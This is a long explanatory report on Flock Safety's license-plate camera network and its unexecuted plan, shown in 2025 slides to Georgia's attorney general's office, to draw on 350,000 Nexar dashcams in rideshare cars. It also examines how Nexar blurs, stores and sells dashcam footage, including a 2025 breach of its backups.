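# Nexar's dashcams and Flock Safety's plan to read license plates from rideshare cars

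## License-plate readers, Flock Safety and Nexar

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that runs the largest network of license-plate cameras in the United States. Nexar sells dashcams and data drawn from the images they take. In an August 2025 presentation to Georgia's attorney general's office, Flock described a "Nexar partnership" covering 350,000 dashcams in rideshare and delivery cars. The slides (from here on, the Georgia presentation) became public in August 2026, and Flock says the deal never took effect. Nexar's possible contribution depends on what Flock's own cameras collect and which places they miss.

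### How a license-plate reader works

A license-plate reader is a camera with software that turns the image of a plate into text. The usual kind stands beside a street or freeway and photographs the backs of passing cars (Michigan Public, 2026). It photographs every car, whether or not the police are interested in the driver. Each stored record, called a plate read, contains the plate text, the image, the time, the location and often the car's make and color.

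Flock's system also records details such as scratches, dents and bumper stickers, according to Grady Newsource, a University of Georgia newsroom. Flock calls the whole description a "Vehicle Signature", according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* adds that the software catalogs trucks, buses and bicycles in the same way.

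An officer who has a plate number can search for it and see where and when cameras recorded it. Officers can also search by description, which is useful because witnesses often remember a car but not its plate. The Next Web (2026) gives the example of a green sedan with an American flag bumper sticker, for which the system returns matching images in seconds.

The hunt for the gunman who killed two people at Brown University in December 2025 depended on a search of this sort. According to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026), investigators had no name or plate number, only a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates. Providence police searched for that description in 30 days of reads from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since December 1. The images showed the plate number, which led police to a rental company,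 and they traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire less than a week after the shooting. The cameras had first recorded the car almost two weeks before the crime, when nobody had any reason to look for it, and this ability to look back is both the main attraction of storing every read and the main objection to it.

A hot list is a list of wanted plates. When a read matches one, police get an alert, ideally while the car is still nearby. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, describes the steps in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026). Software trained on plate designs from all 50 states reads the characters and gives the read a confidence score. The system then compares both the plate and the issuing state with the hot-list entry, discards low-confidence reads and sends the alert. An officer is supposed to check the plate by eye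 before stopping anyone.

Langley says the result is fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. The figure leaves out errors that nobody reported, and it covers only alerts, not the far larger number of stored reads that never match a hot list.

### Flock's network in late 2026

Langley, an electrical engineer, started the company in 2017 after a run of break-ins around Atlanta. Its first buyers were homeowners' associations. Gioino reports that they still made up more than 40% of the business after four years, before police contracts came to dominate. Gwinnett County, Georgia, began with a pilot of 10 cameras in late 2018 and now has 1,100, according to a column in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026).

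The national totals are harder to establish, because Flock does not publish its cameras' locations and news reports repeat figures of different ages. In August 2026 the company told the Washington Post, in an article also run by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that it had more than 120,000 cameras. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* gives the same number from the same source. NOTUS's *D.C. Won’t Say How It’s Using Its Flock Cameras*, also from August, gives "more than 100,000". The best outside check comes from DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras and maps them with volunteers' help. SlashGear reports that by August 20 the group had mapped 133,607 readers of all makes, about 110,000 of them Flock's. Volunteers surely miss some, so Flock's figure is believable.

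Counts of communities also differ, probably because the lower figure is out of date. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock Safety* quoted the company's figure of 5,000 in mid-2025, and Gioino was still using it in August 2026. That same month, Flock told the Post the number was more than 6,000. NOTUS reports about 6,000 across 49 states.

Published counts of the police agencies that use Flock vary. Michigan Public reported more than 5,000 in February 2026. AJC's *This city trusted Flock Safety. Now residents are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported more than 7,000 in August, while the AJC column on Gwinnett from the same month gave 5,000. The gap may partly reflect growth and partly differences in who counts as a customer.

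Flock also told the Post that its cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month. Across 120,000 cameras, that is an average of about 167,000 scans per camera per month, or roughly 5,500 a day. The number must vary widely between cameras on busy roads and those at the gates of quiet subdivisions.

Police are Flock's largest group of customers, but BGR also lists schools, private businesses, prisons, residential communities, parks and places of worship as buyers. *Flock Safety*, an undated profile by the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), puts the number of businesses at 1,000. Flock says it does not pass reads from businesses or homeowners' associations to police by default. Customers can choose to share them, however, and SlashGear notes that a business can open its reads to local police or to federal immigration agencies.

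For most of its history, Flock deleted license-plate reads after 30 days unless local law or the customer's agreement set another period. On August 13, 2026, it cut the default to seven days, which Fortune (2026) reported as a change to the standard window. But Langley wrote in his post that existing customers keep their current retention periods, and Flock Safety told its private customers that the seven-day default is for new law enforcement customers. Thirty days is therefore probably still the usual period in late 2026.

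An agency can still keep reads for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves, according to the company policy cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A new feature called Evidence Mode also lets detectives keep particular reads for an open case. The ACLU cites both options among its reasons for doubting that the new default will change much. Gioino found in an audit by the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general that, under one of the department's agreements, Flock retains data for five years.

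Langley defends the shorter default by citing Flock's own analysis, which found that over 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week. Police may need older reads for the remaining searches, as the Brown case shows. Seven-day retention would have erased any reads from the first days of December before the shooting happened. Police might still have found the plate from later reads, but they would have had a shorter record of the car's movements.

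Agencies in Flock's network can search each other's cameras, and each customer decides which agencies to admit. Once two departments agree to share, an officer in either one can search the plate reads of both. Gioino describes searches that run across thousands of jurisdictions at once. Since August, Flock has let customers filter searches of their cameras by type of offense. In Langley's example, City A lets City B search its cameras for a stolen vehicle, a missing person or a violent crime, but blocks searches related to immigration enforcement.

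Flock will also require case codes for police searches by the end of 2026, except in emergencies, after officers in a series of cases used the system to track current and former partners. None of these measures settles what happens to a read once another agency has copied it. A seven-day limit in one city does not bind a department elsewhere that has already saved the result. Michael De Dora of the digital-rights group Access Now told Gioino that pooling data this way produces a searchable history of Americans' whereabouts.

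Flock is growing but also losing customers. Gioino cites a San Francisco Standard count of 82 Flock contracts that ended between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the first five months of 2026. Langley answered that the customer base is growing ten times as fast as customers are leaving. Investors valued Flock at $8.3 billion in the spring, and over half of its new revenue now comes from products other than plate readers, such as video, gunshot detection and drones.

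### Nexar

Eran Shir and Bruno Fernandez-Ruiz founded Nexar in 2015 and have raised about $150 million for it, according to CTech's *Nexar and Nauto merge in stock deal*. The company sells dashcams to private drivers, rideshare drivers and fleets, though GamesBeat's *How Nauto and Nexar are focused on real-world driving intelligence* says it leans more toward rideshare drivers and consumers than large companies. Nexar describes itself as turning cars into "vision sensors", and it also sells data extracted from the images to carmakers, developers of self-driving cars, insurers and government bodies concerned with roads. By May 2025, its partners included the driverless-taxi company Waymo and the rideshare company Lyft, according to a press release from Nexar (2025). In the July 2026 merger announcement, published by Nauto (2026), Nexar put its network at more than 100 million miles of driving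 a month, across 94% of US roads and more than 50 countries. The 94% figure doesn't measure how often a Nexar car drives down a particular road, which anyone looking for a particular vehicle would need to know.

Nauto, Nexar's merger partner, provides safety cameras and software to trucking and logistics fleets, according to CCJ's *Two fleet safety tech providers plan to merge* (2026). The two companies announced their agreement on July 1, 2026. Shir told CTech that it was a stock deal that would give each side half of the new company. An editor's note in Automotive Fleet's *Nexar-Nauto Merger Aims to Give Fleets Better Safety Intelligence* (2026) says the merger was final as of September 15 and the combined company operates under the name Empiric Earth. Nexar's chief executive, Zach Greenberger, runs it, and Nauto's founder, Stefan Heck, chairs the board. The Georgia presentation dates from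 almost a year before the agreement, so "Nexar" in it refers only to the dashcam company.

### Why moving cameras matter to Flock

A camera on a pole records only the cars that drive past it, but in a heavily covered area, such cameras can still record a great deal. Rose and Hurley (2026), in *Flock was founded in Atlanta*, write that "22 eyes" follow one man on his six-mile drive home from work. The cameras don't record a car that stays on streets without them or sits in a driveway for a week. After a car passes the last camera on its route, police know which way it was heading but have to guess where it went.

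Filling those gaps with more poles is expensive. NOTUS reports that Washington, D.C., signed a one-year, $336,000 contract for 67 Flock cameras in December 2024, which works out to about $5,000 per camera. At that price, a city has good reason to put its cameras on main roads and at the edges of town, where each one catches the most traffic, rather than on a dead-end street where a few dozen cars pass in a day. Flock also sells camera trailers that customers can tow to new sites, but each trailer covers only one spot at a time.

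A camera in a rideshare or delivery car goes wherever passengers and parcels go, including dead-end streets, and it passes parked cars as well as cars in traffic. A parked car can be more useful to an investigator because the read shows where the car is, not just where it was going. Reads repeated over weeks would also tend to show where the owner lives. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, already makes this complaint about fixed readers, which he told Gioino can reveal "where you go to sleep". Cameras that routinely pass people's homes would make that much easier to infer.

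The 350,000 dashcams in the Georgia presentation would have been nearly three times as many as the cameras Flock has now, but that comparison overstates their coverage. A pole camera watches its stretch of road day and night, while a dashcam sees any one place for a few seconds, and only when its driver happens to be working nearby. Dashcams are also absent from large areas. Heck pointed out to GamesBeat that rural areas have no Uber service, and he presented Nauto's rural delivery vehicles as filling that gap.

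Putting cameras in rideshare cars would also have changed who controls them. When asked about retention and sharing, Flock usually says that the local customer owns the reads and sets the rules. When that customer is a city with pole cameras, residents can press their city council to cancel. Denver canceled in February 2026, according to Axios, and gave its plate-reader work to a competitor, Axon. A city council would not have the same control over a dashcam in a driver's own car. Unless the contract or the law provided otherwise, the dashcam could keep collecting images of plates in Denver after the city had ended its dealings with Flock.

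## The Georgia presentation and what the companies said about it

404 Media, a technology news site, revealed Flock's interest in Nexar on August 27, 2025, almost a year before the slides became public. *Flock Wants to Partner With Consumer Dashcam Company* reported that Flock was looking to integrate with Nexar, which could add images from dashcams in private cars to the data Flock offers the police. The reporter, Joseph Cox, relied on two unnamed people who did not have permission to speak to the press. They said the integration was in its early stages. Flock told Cox by email that it was exploring a relationship with Nexar and had no current product with the company. Nexar did not respond to Cox, who contacted its media and marketing departments and an executive on LinkedIn.

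Cox's first tip went further than Flock's confirmation. In a 404 Media staff blog from the same week, he recalled hearing that Flock "was going to partner" with the dashcam company. A second source supported the tip, and Flock then confirmed that it was exploring a relationship. The difference is weak evidence of a finished deal, because people close to a negotiation often think it is further along than the company will admit to a reporter, and sometimes they are wrong. In the slides it showed in Georgia that month, Flock described the arrangement in firmer terms than either the sources or the email.

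### Flock's entry in Nexar's client list

404 Media's *This Company Turns Dashcams into ‘Virtual CCTV Cameras.’ Then Hackers Got In*, published on September 4, 2025, describes a file that a hacker took from Nexar's internal systems. The file lists companies and public bodies that, according to Nexar, had had access to its data, with the products and places matched to each. One product, CityStream, shows blurred road images on a map, along with the signs and hazards that software has found in them. Another, Virtual Cam, lets a client view one place over time through passing dashcams.

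Flock's entry has "All" under product and "Worldwide" under location. At least two other entries are narrower. The New York Police Department (NYPD) appears with Virtual Cam, and an entry marked "IDF" has Virtual Cam data for Israel.

It would be easy to take Flock's entry as proof of a large data purchase, but the file is poor evidence of purchases. Cox told the radio station KJZZ (2025) that the companies in it had dealt with Nexar "in some form about potentially buying this data". The replies he collected from organizations on the list mostly fit that description:

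- Microsoft said it had explored using Nexar's images for mapmaking before March 2023 and had stopped at the evaluation stage.
- Amazon said it had evaluated the data for driver safety a few years earlier and decided not to work with Nexar.
- Apple said it had not entered a partnership.
- The NYPD said it had no formal relationship or contract with Nexar and had not bought any data. Its spokesperson did not reply when Cox asked about an informal relationship.

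Bruno Fernandez-Ruiz, Nexar's cofounder and chief technology officer, contradicted one of the company's own entries, telling Cox that Nexar does not work with the Israeli military. All of these organizations had a reason to play down their links to a company that had just been breached. But Microsoft and Amazon both admitted to an evaluation, which suggests that Nexar's staff listed organizations well before any sale.

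Flock's entry has better support than most because both companies confirmed they were in contact. A Flock spokesperson told Cox that Flock and Nexar "do not currently have an integration" and that Flock had no products available for customers. Fernandez-Ruiz said Flock had access to CityStream as part of a "collective partnership evaluation", and that this access was "definitively restricted to blurred, unidentifiable data".

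Fernandez-Ruiz meant this as reassurance, but it confirmed that Flock already had some of Nexar's data and that the two companies were considering a partnership. He mentioned only CityStream, whereas the file has "All". He may have used "CityStream" to mean the whole data business, or the person who filled in the file may have been careless.

Nexar also describes the images in Virtual Cam as anonymized, so access to both products should not have given Flock a readable plate. This makes the discrepancy less important. Flock could have used blurred images to learn where Nexar's cars drove and how often they passed a given corner. To read plates, it would have needed something that Nexar did not offer ordinary data customers, and neither company has said whether they discussed that.

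### How the slides became public

Cox's August 2025 story was about dashcams in people's personal cars. 404 Media's *Flock Pitched a Plan To Turn Uber and Lyft Drivers Into Roaming*, published on August 7, 2026, focused instead on rideshare and delivery cars and was based on the Georgia presentation. The published accounts date the presentation to August 2025 but don't give the exact day, so it could have come shortly before or after Flock's email to Cox.

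Some outlets described the slides as leaked. Wieland (2026) does so in the headline, *According To Leaked Pitch, Flock Cameras Were Once Nearly Put In Ubers*. The Next Web's *Flock pitched turning 350,000 Uber and Lyft drivers into a roaming surveillance* also calls the presentation leaked, then explains that it came from a public records request.

Tom's Guide's *Flock reportedly planned to co-opt Uber and Lyft vehicles* reports that a Georgia resident obtained the slides through a records request and shared them with 404 Media. TechSpot identifies the resident as Jason Hunyar, a blogger who covers Flock's activities in the state.

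There is little reason to doubt that the slides are genuine. They came from government files, so a government office received them, whereas a leaked slide might be an internal draft that no customer ever saw. Anyone else can request the same record. Flock's reply to Cox also addressed the deal and, as far as he reported it, did not dispute the slides.

Hunyar lives in Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, and began filing records requests about the city's Flock cameras in late 2025, according to WSB-TV. The records he obtained show that more than 17 million searches included data from Dunwoody's cameras. They also show that 87 agencies searched that data more often than Dunwoody's police did. The police attribute this to nationwide searches for particular plates.

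Hunyar's posts draw closely on such files. *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?* reproduces timestamped entries from the city's Flock event log and gives the number of the request that produced it. Hunyar openly opposes Flock and wants Dunwoody to cancel its contract, so his interpretations warrant caution. His opposition matters less for the Georgia presentation, because Flock wrote the words in question.

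### The sentence about Nexar

The evidence in the slides consists of two short sentences, which FlowingData, a site about data and statistics, reproduces from 404 Media's story. In the first, Flock wrote that hundreds of businesses and homeowners' associations in Georgia "are part of the network". In the second, it wrote, "Plus Nexar partnership which includes 350k Uber/Lyft and other delivery service devices."

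Together, the sentences look like a list of private cameras that add to those police have installed. Flock was telling a state law-enforcement office that its network went well beyond government cameras, and it seems to have mentioned Nexar's dashcams to make the network look bigger. This probably explains why the sentence about Nexar is so short, as Flock may have had no separate dashcam product to describe.

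The sentence in Flock's presentation describes the "partnership" in the present tense ("includes"), as if it already existed. Most press coverage calls the partnership "proposed" or "planned", but neither word appears in the sentence. Someone in the attorney general's office who had only that sentence could reasonably have concluded that 350,000 dashcams were already feeding Flock's network, or were about to. In the same month, Flock told 404 Media that it was only exploring a relationship and had no product. Unless the companies agreed on a partnership and dropped it within weeks, Flock described it to the state office as further along than it did to the press. The presenter may have corrected that impression aloud, which the slides would not show.

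It is unclear from the sentence whether software in the dashcam would have read the plates or Nexar would have sent images to Flock to read. The sentence also omits a start date, which agencies could have searched the results, and how long Flock would have kept them.

404 Media could not tell from the presentation whether Uber, Lyft or their drivers would have known about the collection. The Next Web writes that passengers "certainly would not have been told", but Flock's sentence doesn't mention passengers or notice of any kind. Passengers might well not have been told, since Flock's fixed cameras record people without telling them individually, but that is a guess because nobody has published the system's rules.

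Nothing in the sentence shows that Uber and Lyft had agreed to take part, though the phrase "Uber/Lyft" could suggest it. A Nexar dashcam bought by an Uber driver is an "Uber device" only in a loose sense, and Flock could have counted such cameras without either company knowing. Lyft was already a Nexar partner and appears in the client list that the hacker took, but neither fact connects Lyft to Flock.

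Some reports also get the hardware wrong. TechSpot describes a plan to install Flock's plate readers on the vehicles, and The Next Web writes of equipping drivers with dashcams. The devices in Flock's sentence are Nexar's, and the reason to work with Nexar would have been that drivers had already bought and mounted them. Flock could have added many cameras without paying for poles, and the plan could have moved quickly once the companies had agreed on terms and solved the technical problems.

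### What the 350,000 figure means

TechSpot places all 350,000 vehicles in Georgia, but Flock did not say where the dashcams were, and the number is far too high for one state. Georgia has about 11 million people, so it would mean one rideshare or delivery car with a Nexar camera for roughly every 30 residents. The mistake is understandable, because Flock refers to businesses and homeowners' associations "in GA" in the sentence before the one about Nexar.

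Nexar's own figures rule it out more firmly. In October 2025, and again in 2026, the company said its whole network had about 350,000 cameras, including those of private drivers and people who drive for work. Georgia has about 3% of the US population, so it would have around 11,000 of the cameras if all of them were in the United States and spread in proportion to population. The real number could be higher, since Atlanta is a big rideshare market, or lower, since Nexar also operates abroad.

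A second problem is that Flock described all 350,000 devices as rideshare and delivery devices, while Nexar gave nearly the same number for its whole network. Most likely, someone at Flock took the size of the whole network and labeled it "Uber/Lyft and other delivery service", either because they misunderstood Nexar or because working drivers, who are on the road for hours a day, make a better pitch than commuters.

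Another possible explanation, though a less likely one, is that Nexar told Flock that half of its cameras were in rideshare and delivery cars. When Cox wrote his first story in August 2025, Nexar's website still gave 700,000 as the number of vehicles supplying its data, and half of that is 350,000. That share would fit with Nexar's reputation for selling heavily to rideshare drivers, but the whole network would have had to shrink by half within about two months to reach the total that Nexar gave in October. It seems more likely that the 700,000 was out of date, or counted every vehicle that had ever contributed images, and that Flock received the newer total during its evaluation.

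The mileage also fits the first explanation better. According to the same website, Nexar's customers drove 150 million miles a month. For a network of 350,000 vehicles, that is about 430 miles each, which seems low if all of them belonged to working drivers.

If Flock did relabel the total, the plan included fewer than 350,000 rideshare and delivery cars, possibly far fewer. Nexar would have to publish a breakdown by type of driver to settle the question. The total would still matter, because cameras in commuters' cars can photograph plates too. But commuters drive the same few roads at the same hours, so a network with many of them would cover less of a city than Flock's description implies.

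The relabeling would also have changed who was in the plan. Most of the 2026 coverage is about gig workers becoming part of a police network. If the 350,000 included everyone with a contributing Nexar camera, the plan would also have included people who bought a dashcam only to protect themselves after a crash. That is closer to what Cox described in August 2025, before anyone had seen the slides.

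### The companies' statements

Flock has made three statements to 404 Media about Nexar. The table lists them alongside the sentence from Flock's slides and the other companies' responses.

| Date | Who | Statement or response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Flock, to the Georgia attorney general's office | "Nexar partnership which includes 350k" devices |
| August 27, 2025 | Flock, to 404 Media | Exploring a relationship; no current product offering |
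| September 4, 2025 | Flock, to 404 Media | No current integration; no products available for customers |
| September 4, 2025 | Nexar, to 404 Media | Flock has access only to blurred data, as part of an evaluation |
| August 7, 2026 | Flock, to 404 Media | Never executed the partnership |
| August 2026 | Nexar, Uber and Lyft | Did not respond to 404 Media |

Flock's three statements to the press are consistent with one another and with Nexar's account, but the slide does not fit with them. A company could explore a partnership in August, still have no integration in September and never complete the deal. An evaluation with blurred data, as Nexar described, is also what one would expect at an early stage.

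The statements are narrower than they may first appear. In 2025, Flock twice limited its answer to the present with the word "currently", which was accurate for a company in talks, without disclosing its plans. "Never executed" covers the whole period and is the strongest of the three, but its meaning is slightly uncertain. Executing an agreement usually means signing it in legal language, but it can also mean carrying it out in ordinary business language. Flock might have meant that it never signed a contract with Nexar, or that it had some kind of agreement and didn't go ahead.

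Under either meaning, Flock is denying that Nexar's dashcams became part of its network. But a small technical trial might not count as executing a partnership. Flock has not explained in these statements why the talks ended. The public reports and the breach came within weeks of the presentation, and either could have made Nexar a less attractive partner, but there is no direct evidence that either did.

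Carscoops' *Flock Reportedly Pitched Turning 350,000 Ubers And Lyfts Into License Plate Scanners* (2026) also notes that Uber, Lyft and Nexar did not answer 404 Media, and their silence is hard to interpret. Uber and Lyft may have known nothing about the plan, or they may not have wanted their names in another story about it. Nexar was willing to answer questions in September 2025, after the breach, and by August 2026 it was in the middle of its merger with Nauto. Carscoops, The Next Web, Tom's Guide and TechSpot quote nobody from the attorney general's office, so it is unclear from their coverage whether officials there asked about the dashcams, wanted access to them or even noticed the sentence.

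### Whether the plan is dead

Tim Cushing doubts that Flock has given up on the idea. In Techdirt's *Flock Once Tried To Turn Every Ride Share Driver Into Part Of*, published on August 25, 2026, he argues that nothing on the record rules out the plan, partly because none of the parties, including Flock, has responded with an official statement. This is wrong. His own article reports a few paragraphs earlier that Flock said on the record, by email, that the partnership never materialized.

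Cushing's other point is better. Flock has not explained why it dropped the plan, and if the reason was timing or publicity, it could revive the plan later. "Never executed" describes only the past. The Next Web also argues that the denial doesn't settle the question, because Flock had already pitched the idea to law enforcement "as a product". That overstates what the slide shows. Flock told Cox in the same month that it had no product with Nexar, and companies often advertise features and partners before they have them.

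In 2025, Flock planned to use hacked data in Nova, a product meant to help police get from a license plate to a person. It dropped the hacked data after 404 Media exposed the plan and employees objected. FlowingData also mentions a partnership Flock had planned with Ring, the doorbell-camera company. Flock's habit of pursuing new sources of data and sometimes abandoning them makes its denial about Nexar believable, but Flock is also fairly likely to try something similar again, with Nexar or another company.

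Flock's reasons for wanting moving cameras have, if anything, become stronger. Tom's Guide notes that opponents have been mapping Flock's poles and cutting some down, and suggests that Flock could respond by turning to mobile cameras, which nobody can map. But Flock is losing city contracts over privacy and has spent the summer of 2026 announcing new limits on its system. Reviving such a heavily criticized plan would undercut that effort. Empiric Earth, the company formed by Nexar's merger with Nauto, would also have to agree to a new deal, and its trucking and delivery customers might object to their vehicles collecting data for police.

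Wieland's September 28 article errs in the opposite direction from Cushing's. The evidence doesn't show that the cameras were "nearly" put in Ubers and Lyfts, as the headline claims. According to Cox's sources, the integration was at an early stage, and the only access to Nexar's data that either company has confirmed was to images with the plates blurred.

### What a sales slide can prove

Flock made these slides to persuade, so they are good evidence of what it wanted its audience to believe. They show that in August 2025 someone at Flock thought the Nexar dashcams would appeal to a state attorney general's office and was willing to present them as part of Flock's offering. The slides are stronger evidence of intent than the anonymous sources could provide, because Flock put the idea in writing for a government office. They also show that interest in the dashcams had spread beyond whoever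 was negotiating with Nexar to the people dealing with customers.

The same purpose makes the slides weak evidence about technology. A salesperson can add a partner to a presentation after a few promising meetings, before anyone has checked whether the partner's cameras can read plates at night or whether its contracts with drivers allow it. If Flock got the 350,000 figure by relabeling Nexar's total, it handled at least one fact in the sentence loosely.

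A signed contract, a data feed between the companies, or a single plate read with a Nexar dashcam as its source would be evidence of a working system. A Nexar network open to police would probably also appear in police records like the files Hunyar obtained from Dunwoody, which list camera networks by name and record when outside agencies gained access to them. Hunyar suspects that the logs are incomplete, so the absence of such an entry would count against a secret trial but not rule one out.

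## What Nexar's cameras record, blur, store and sell

Nexar blurs license plates in the road images it sells, so those images would be of little use to a plate-reading company. But its cameras record the plates, and some of that video leaves the car unblurred. What happens to a recording depends on the driver's camera, subscription and settings, and on what Nexar wants the footage for.

### From the windshield to the client

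A Nexar camera films the road ahead, and some setups also film the cabin or the road behind. According to Nexar's home page, the budget model records in 1080p and the premium one in 4K. Subscribers to a $9.99-a-month plan can also have the camera monitor the car while it is parked. Nexar's *Privacy policy* (2025) says the company collects data from each camera, including images, video, GPS location, motion readings and the driver's app ID.

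Nexar's *Driving the Future* describes how software in the camera blurs whatever might identify somebody before uploading an image to the shared network. A neural network (a program trained on examples) finds faces, pedestrians, license plates and the car's own dashboard, where a parking permit or a letter might reveal who the driver is. The camera then applies a Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbors, to those areas.

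Nexar used to receive readable plates from its users' cameras and blur them after the upload. Around 2020, Matan Friedmann, a research scientist at Nexar, wrote that the company's plate and face detectors ran on its own server, on every incoming image. To train the plate detector, a team of annotators had marked all the visible plates in road images from cities around the world. Nexar has since moved the blurring into the camera, which is an improvement because nobody can steal or subpoena a plate number from the company if it never received it. But blurring is a software setting, which Nexar has changed before and could change again.

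Nexar's *Driving the Future* says this process "guarantees" fully anonymized data. No detector catches every plate, however, and Nexar is more careful in its legal documents. Its *Privacy Notice for Third Party Provided Services* (2025) covers fleets that get their cameras through an insurer or a reseller. The notice acknowledges that "Derived Data", Nexar's term for material it makes from the footage, is mostly anonymized but may still contain strangers' faces and license plates. Nexar shares Derived Data with mapmaking companies, so at least one readable plate has very likely reached a client this way. A few stray plates would be no use for a search system, though, because it needs most of the plates its cameras pass.

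Nexar also shares far fewer images than its cameras take. Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery* that the data company, not the driver, decides when to take an image and how many to upload. While they were collecting Nexar's images of New York, the company announced that it was cutting the number it uploaded each day, citing operating costs.

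An earlier Nexar product, a free public map called LiveMap that launched in New York in 2019, had even stricter limits. It used only a few frames from any one ride and dropped those from the start and end so that nobody could follow a driver home. If Nexar still limits its images this way, most of the cars a dashcam passed would never appear in the shared feed, so it would make a poor plate-tracking system even without the blur.

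Under Nexar's privacy policy, a Nexar One camera used with the Nexar Classic app uploads no road images unless it has both a cellular module and a paid plan. It is unclear how many of Nexar's 350,000 cameras upload none for this reason.

The images that get through go into several products. Anyone can view recent ones on CityStream's public map, and companies or public bodies can pay for more data. In a demonstration of Virtual Cam described by 404 Media, a user picks a spot in New York, sees the newest dashcam image of it and scrolls back through a timeline of older ones. Nexar advertises Virtual Cam as a way to place "virtual CCTV cameras" at points of interest in hundreds of US cities, and offers to detect and map any object a client cares about.

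The comparison with CCTV overstates Virtual Cam's coverage. Franchi and colleagues collected an average of 3,444 new images every 15 minutes in New York, from an area of about 350 square miles, or roughly 10 images per square mile. A fixed camera would have recorded its one corner for the whole 15 minutes. Virtual Cam is therefore better suited to checking whether a construction site has grown since last week than to finding out who drove past it this morning.

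Nexar shares blurred video as well as still images. Developers of driver-assistance and self-driving systems use its clips of real driving, often of rare events such as a pedestrian behaving unpredictably, to train and test their software. The client list from the 2025 breach includes Google, the game company Niantic, and the cities of Los Angeles and Austin, in addition to the companies that denied buying anything. Google told 404 Media that it updates its maps with images from other companies but would not discuss specific companies.

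### The video that Nexar does not blur

Drivers buy dashcams mainly as protection in disputes, and a recording of a hit-and-run is much less useful if the other car's plate is unreadable. Nexar's backup service therefore has to store the video as recorded, including plates, faces and voices. On the paid plan, footage uploads to the cloud automatically, so a driver still has the evidence if someone steals or smashes the camera.

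Nexar also keeps unblurred footage to train its own software. According to the privacy policy, this footage consists of portions of the video from both road-facing and cabin cameras, and it may show pedestrians, other drivers and license plates. Nexar uses it to improve the detection of road signs, work zones and distracted drivers, and to improve the blurring itself. Unblurred footage is hard to avoid when training the blurring software, because a program can't learn to find license plates from images where they are already blurred.

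Nexar promises that only the people developing its AI can open the training data, that the data is encrypted, and that it is kept for a limited time, but it doesn't say how long. If a driver deletes a ride or closes their account, Nexar also deletes the matching training data.

Drivers have less control over training than over the shared map. Nexar's policy gives "consent" as the legal basis for sharing blurred images, and drivers can turn the sharing off in the app. For training, Nexar relies on "legitimate interest", a ground in European privacy law that does not require the person's agreement. The app setting described in the policy covers anonymized content, so a driver who turns it off could reasonably believe that Nexar no longer uses their footage, when the company may still be training on the unblurred version.

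Nexar also makes conflicting claims on its home page about who can access drivers' footage. It says it trains its AI on footage that includes "non-anonymized content", but further down the page it advertises "end-to-end encryption" and storage that only the driver can access. End-to-end encryption usually means that the company storing a file has no key to open it. Nexar could not train its AI on video it can't open, so the encryption claim cannot be true of all the footage in its cloud.

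Nothing in these documents suggests that Nexar sells either kind of unblurred video to mapmakers or other data clients. But both exist, and the backups in particular would have been much more useful to Flock than the CityStream images that Nexar says Flock received.

### The September 2025 breach

The public learned about the backups because a hacker got into them. After 404 Media's first story about Nexar, the hacker contacted Cox and said they had already broken into the company. Cox told KJZZ that the hacker had considered warning Nexar directly, and that hackers often go to a journalist because companies are more likely to fix a problem when a journalist calls.

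Nexar stored recordings in a "bucket" on Amazon's cloud service, which Malwarebytes' *Nexar dashcam video database hacked* (2025) compares to a folder for any kind of file. Every Nexar dashcam contained a digital key to this bucket so that it could upload its own recordings. But the key had far too many permissions, so anyone who extracted it from one camera could view and even delete the recordings from all the others, according to Cox. The hacker said the break-in took about two hours.

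The hacker said the bucket held more than 130 terabytes of data, including raw video and GPS records. Cox did not see all of it, but the hacker gave him a few dozen recordings to verify the claim. One showed a parent soothing a baby, and another showed a person on a video call. A third showed what looked like a rideshare driver picking up passengers, whose faces were clearly visible. Fernandez-Ruiz, Nexar's chief technology officer, told Cox that the recordings were users' private backups.

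The hacker's figure of 130 terabytes for one of Nexar's buckets is small compared with what the company's cameras film. At a gigabyte an hour, which would be heavy compression for a dashcam, that is about 130,000 hours of video. Cars in Nexar's network drive more than 100 million miles a month, or over 3 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour, so the bucket could hold at most about 4% of a single month's driving. Nexar may have stored more elsewhere, but the bucket's size fits a service that saves selected clips, such as crashes and hard braking, rather than everything its cameras see.

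Nexar fixed the problem within days of Cox getting in touch. Another security researcher later told Cox that they had warned the company about a week before he did. On its home page, Nexar now admits to a security incident that "did not meet our standards" and says it tightened access, improved its monitoring and hired outside experts. It dates the incident to early 2025, but Cox reported the breach and the fix in September. Nexar may have had two incidents that year, but the page describes only one, so a mistake on the page seems more likely.

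Nexar claims that it anonymizes data before the data leaves the camera. The breach showed that this is false for the backups, because unblurred video was stored on a server with location data. The claim may well be true for the shared road images. Cox found plates, faces and dashboards blurred on the public map, and nothing he reported from the hack suggests that Nexar kept unblurred copies of those images.

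Nexar's claim that data is anonymized before it leaves the device is more misleading in some versions than in others. On its home page, Nexar limits the claim to "Road Safety" data, its name for the shared images. In a 2026 post about its network, Nexar makes the claim without that limit, then explains that the driving data is separated from the driver's identity. That protects only the driver, because removing a driver's name from a video doesn't hide the license plate of the car in front.

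Unblurred videos can also reveal who recorded the blurred images on Nexar's public map. The hacker noticed an image on the map that showed a user on the road to the CIA's headquarters, then found an unblurred video from the same user in the stolen backups. At the end of the clip, the user could be seen taking the camera off the dashboard. Blurring an image gives limited protection against anyone who can match it to an unblurred video from the same driver, and Nexar itself would have had the access to do that all along.

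### What drivers agree to

Nexar has described the choice to share road images in several ways, some of which conflict.

| Where | When | What happens if the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nexar's questions and answers on LiveMap | 2019 | Nexar may use the images; drivers can opt out by email |
| Nexar's privacy policy | September 2025 | Sharing is on, except where the law requires opt-in |
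| Fernandez-Ruiz, to 404 Media | September 2025 | It depends on the jurisdiction |
| Nexar's post about its network | 2026 | Sharing is off; the app offers it during setup |
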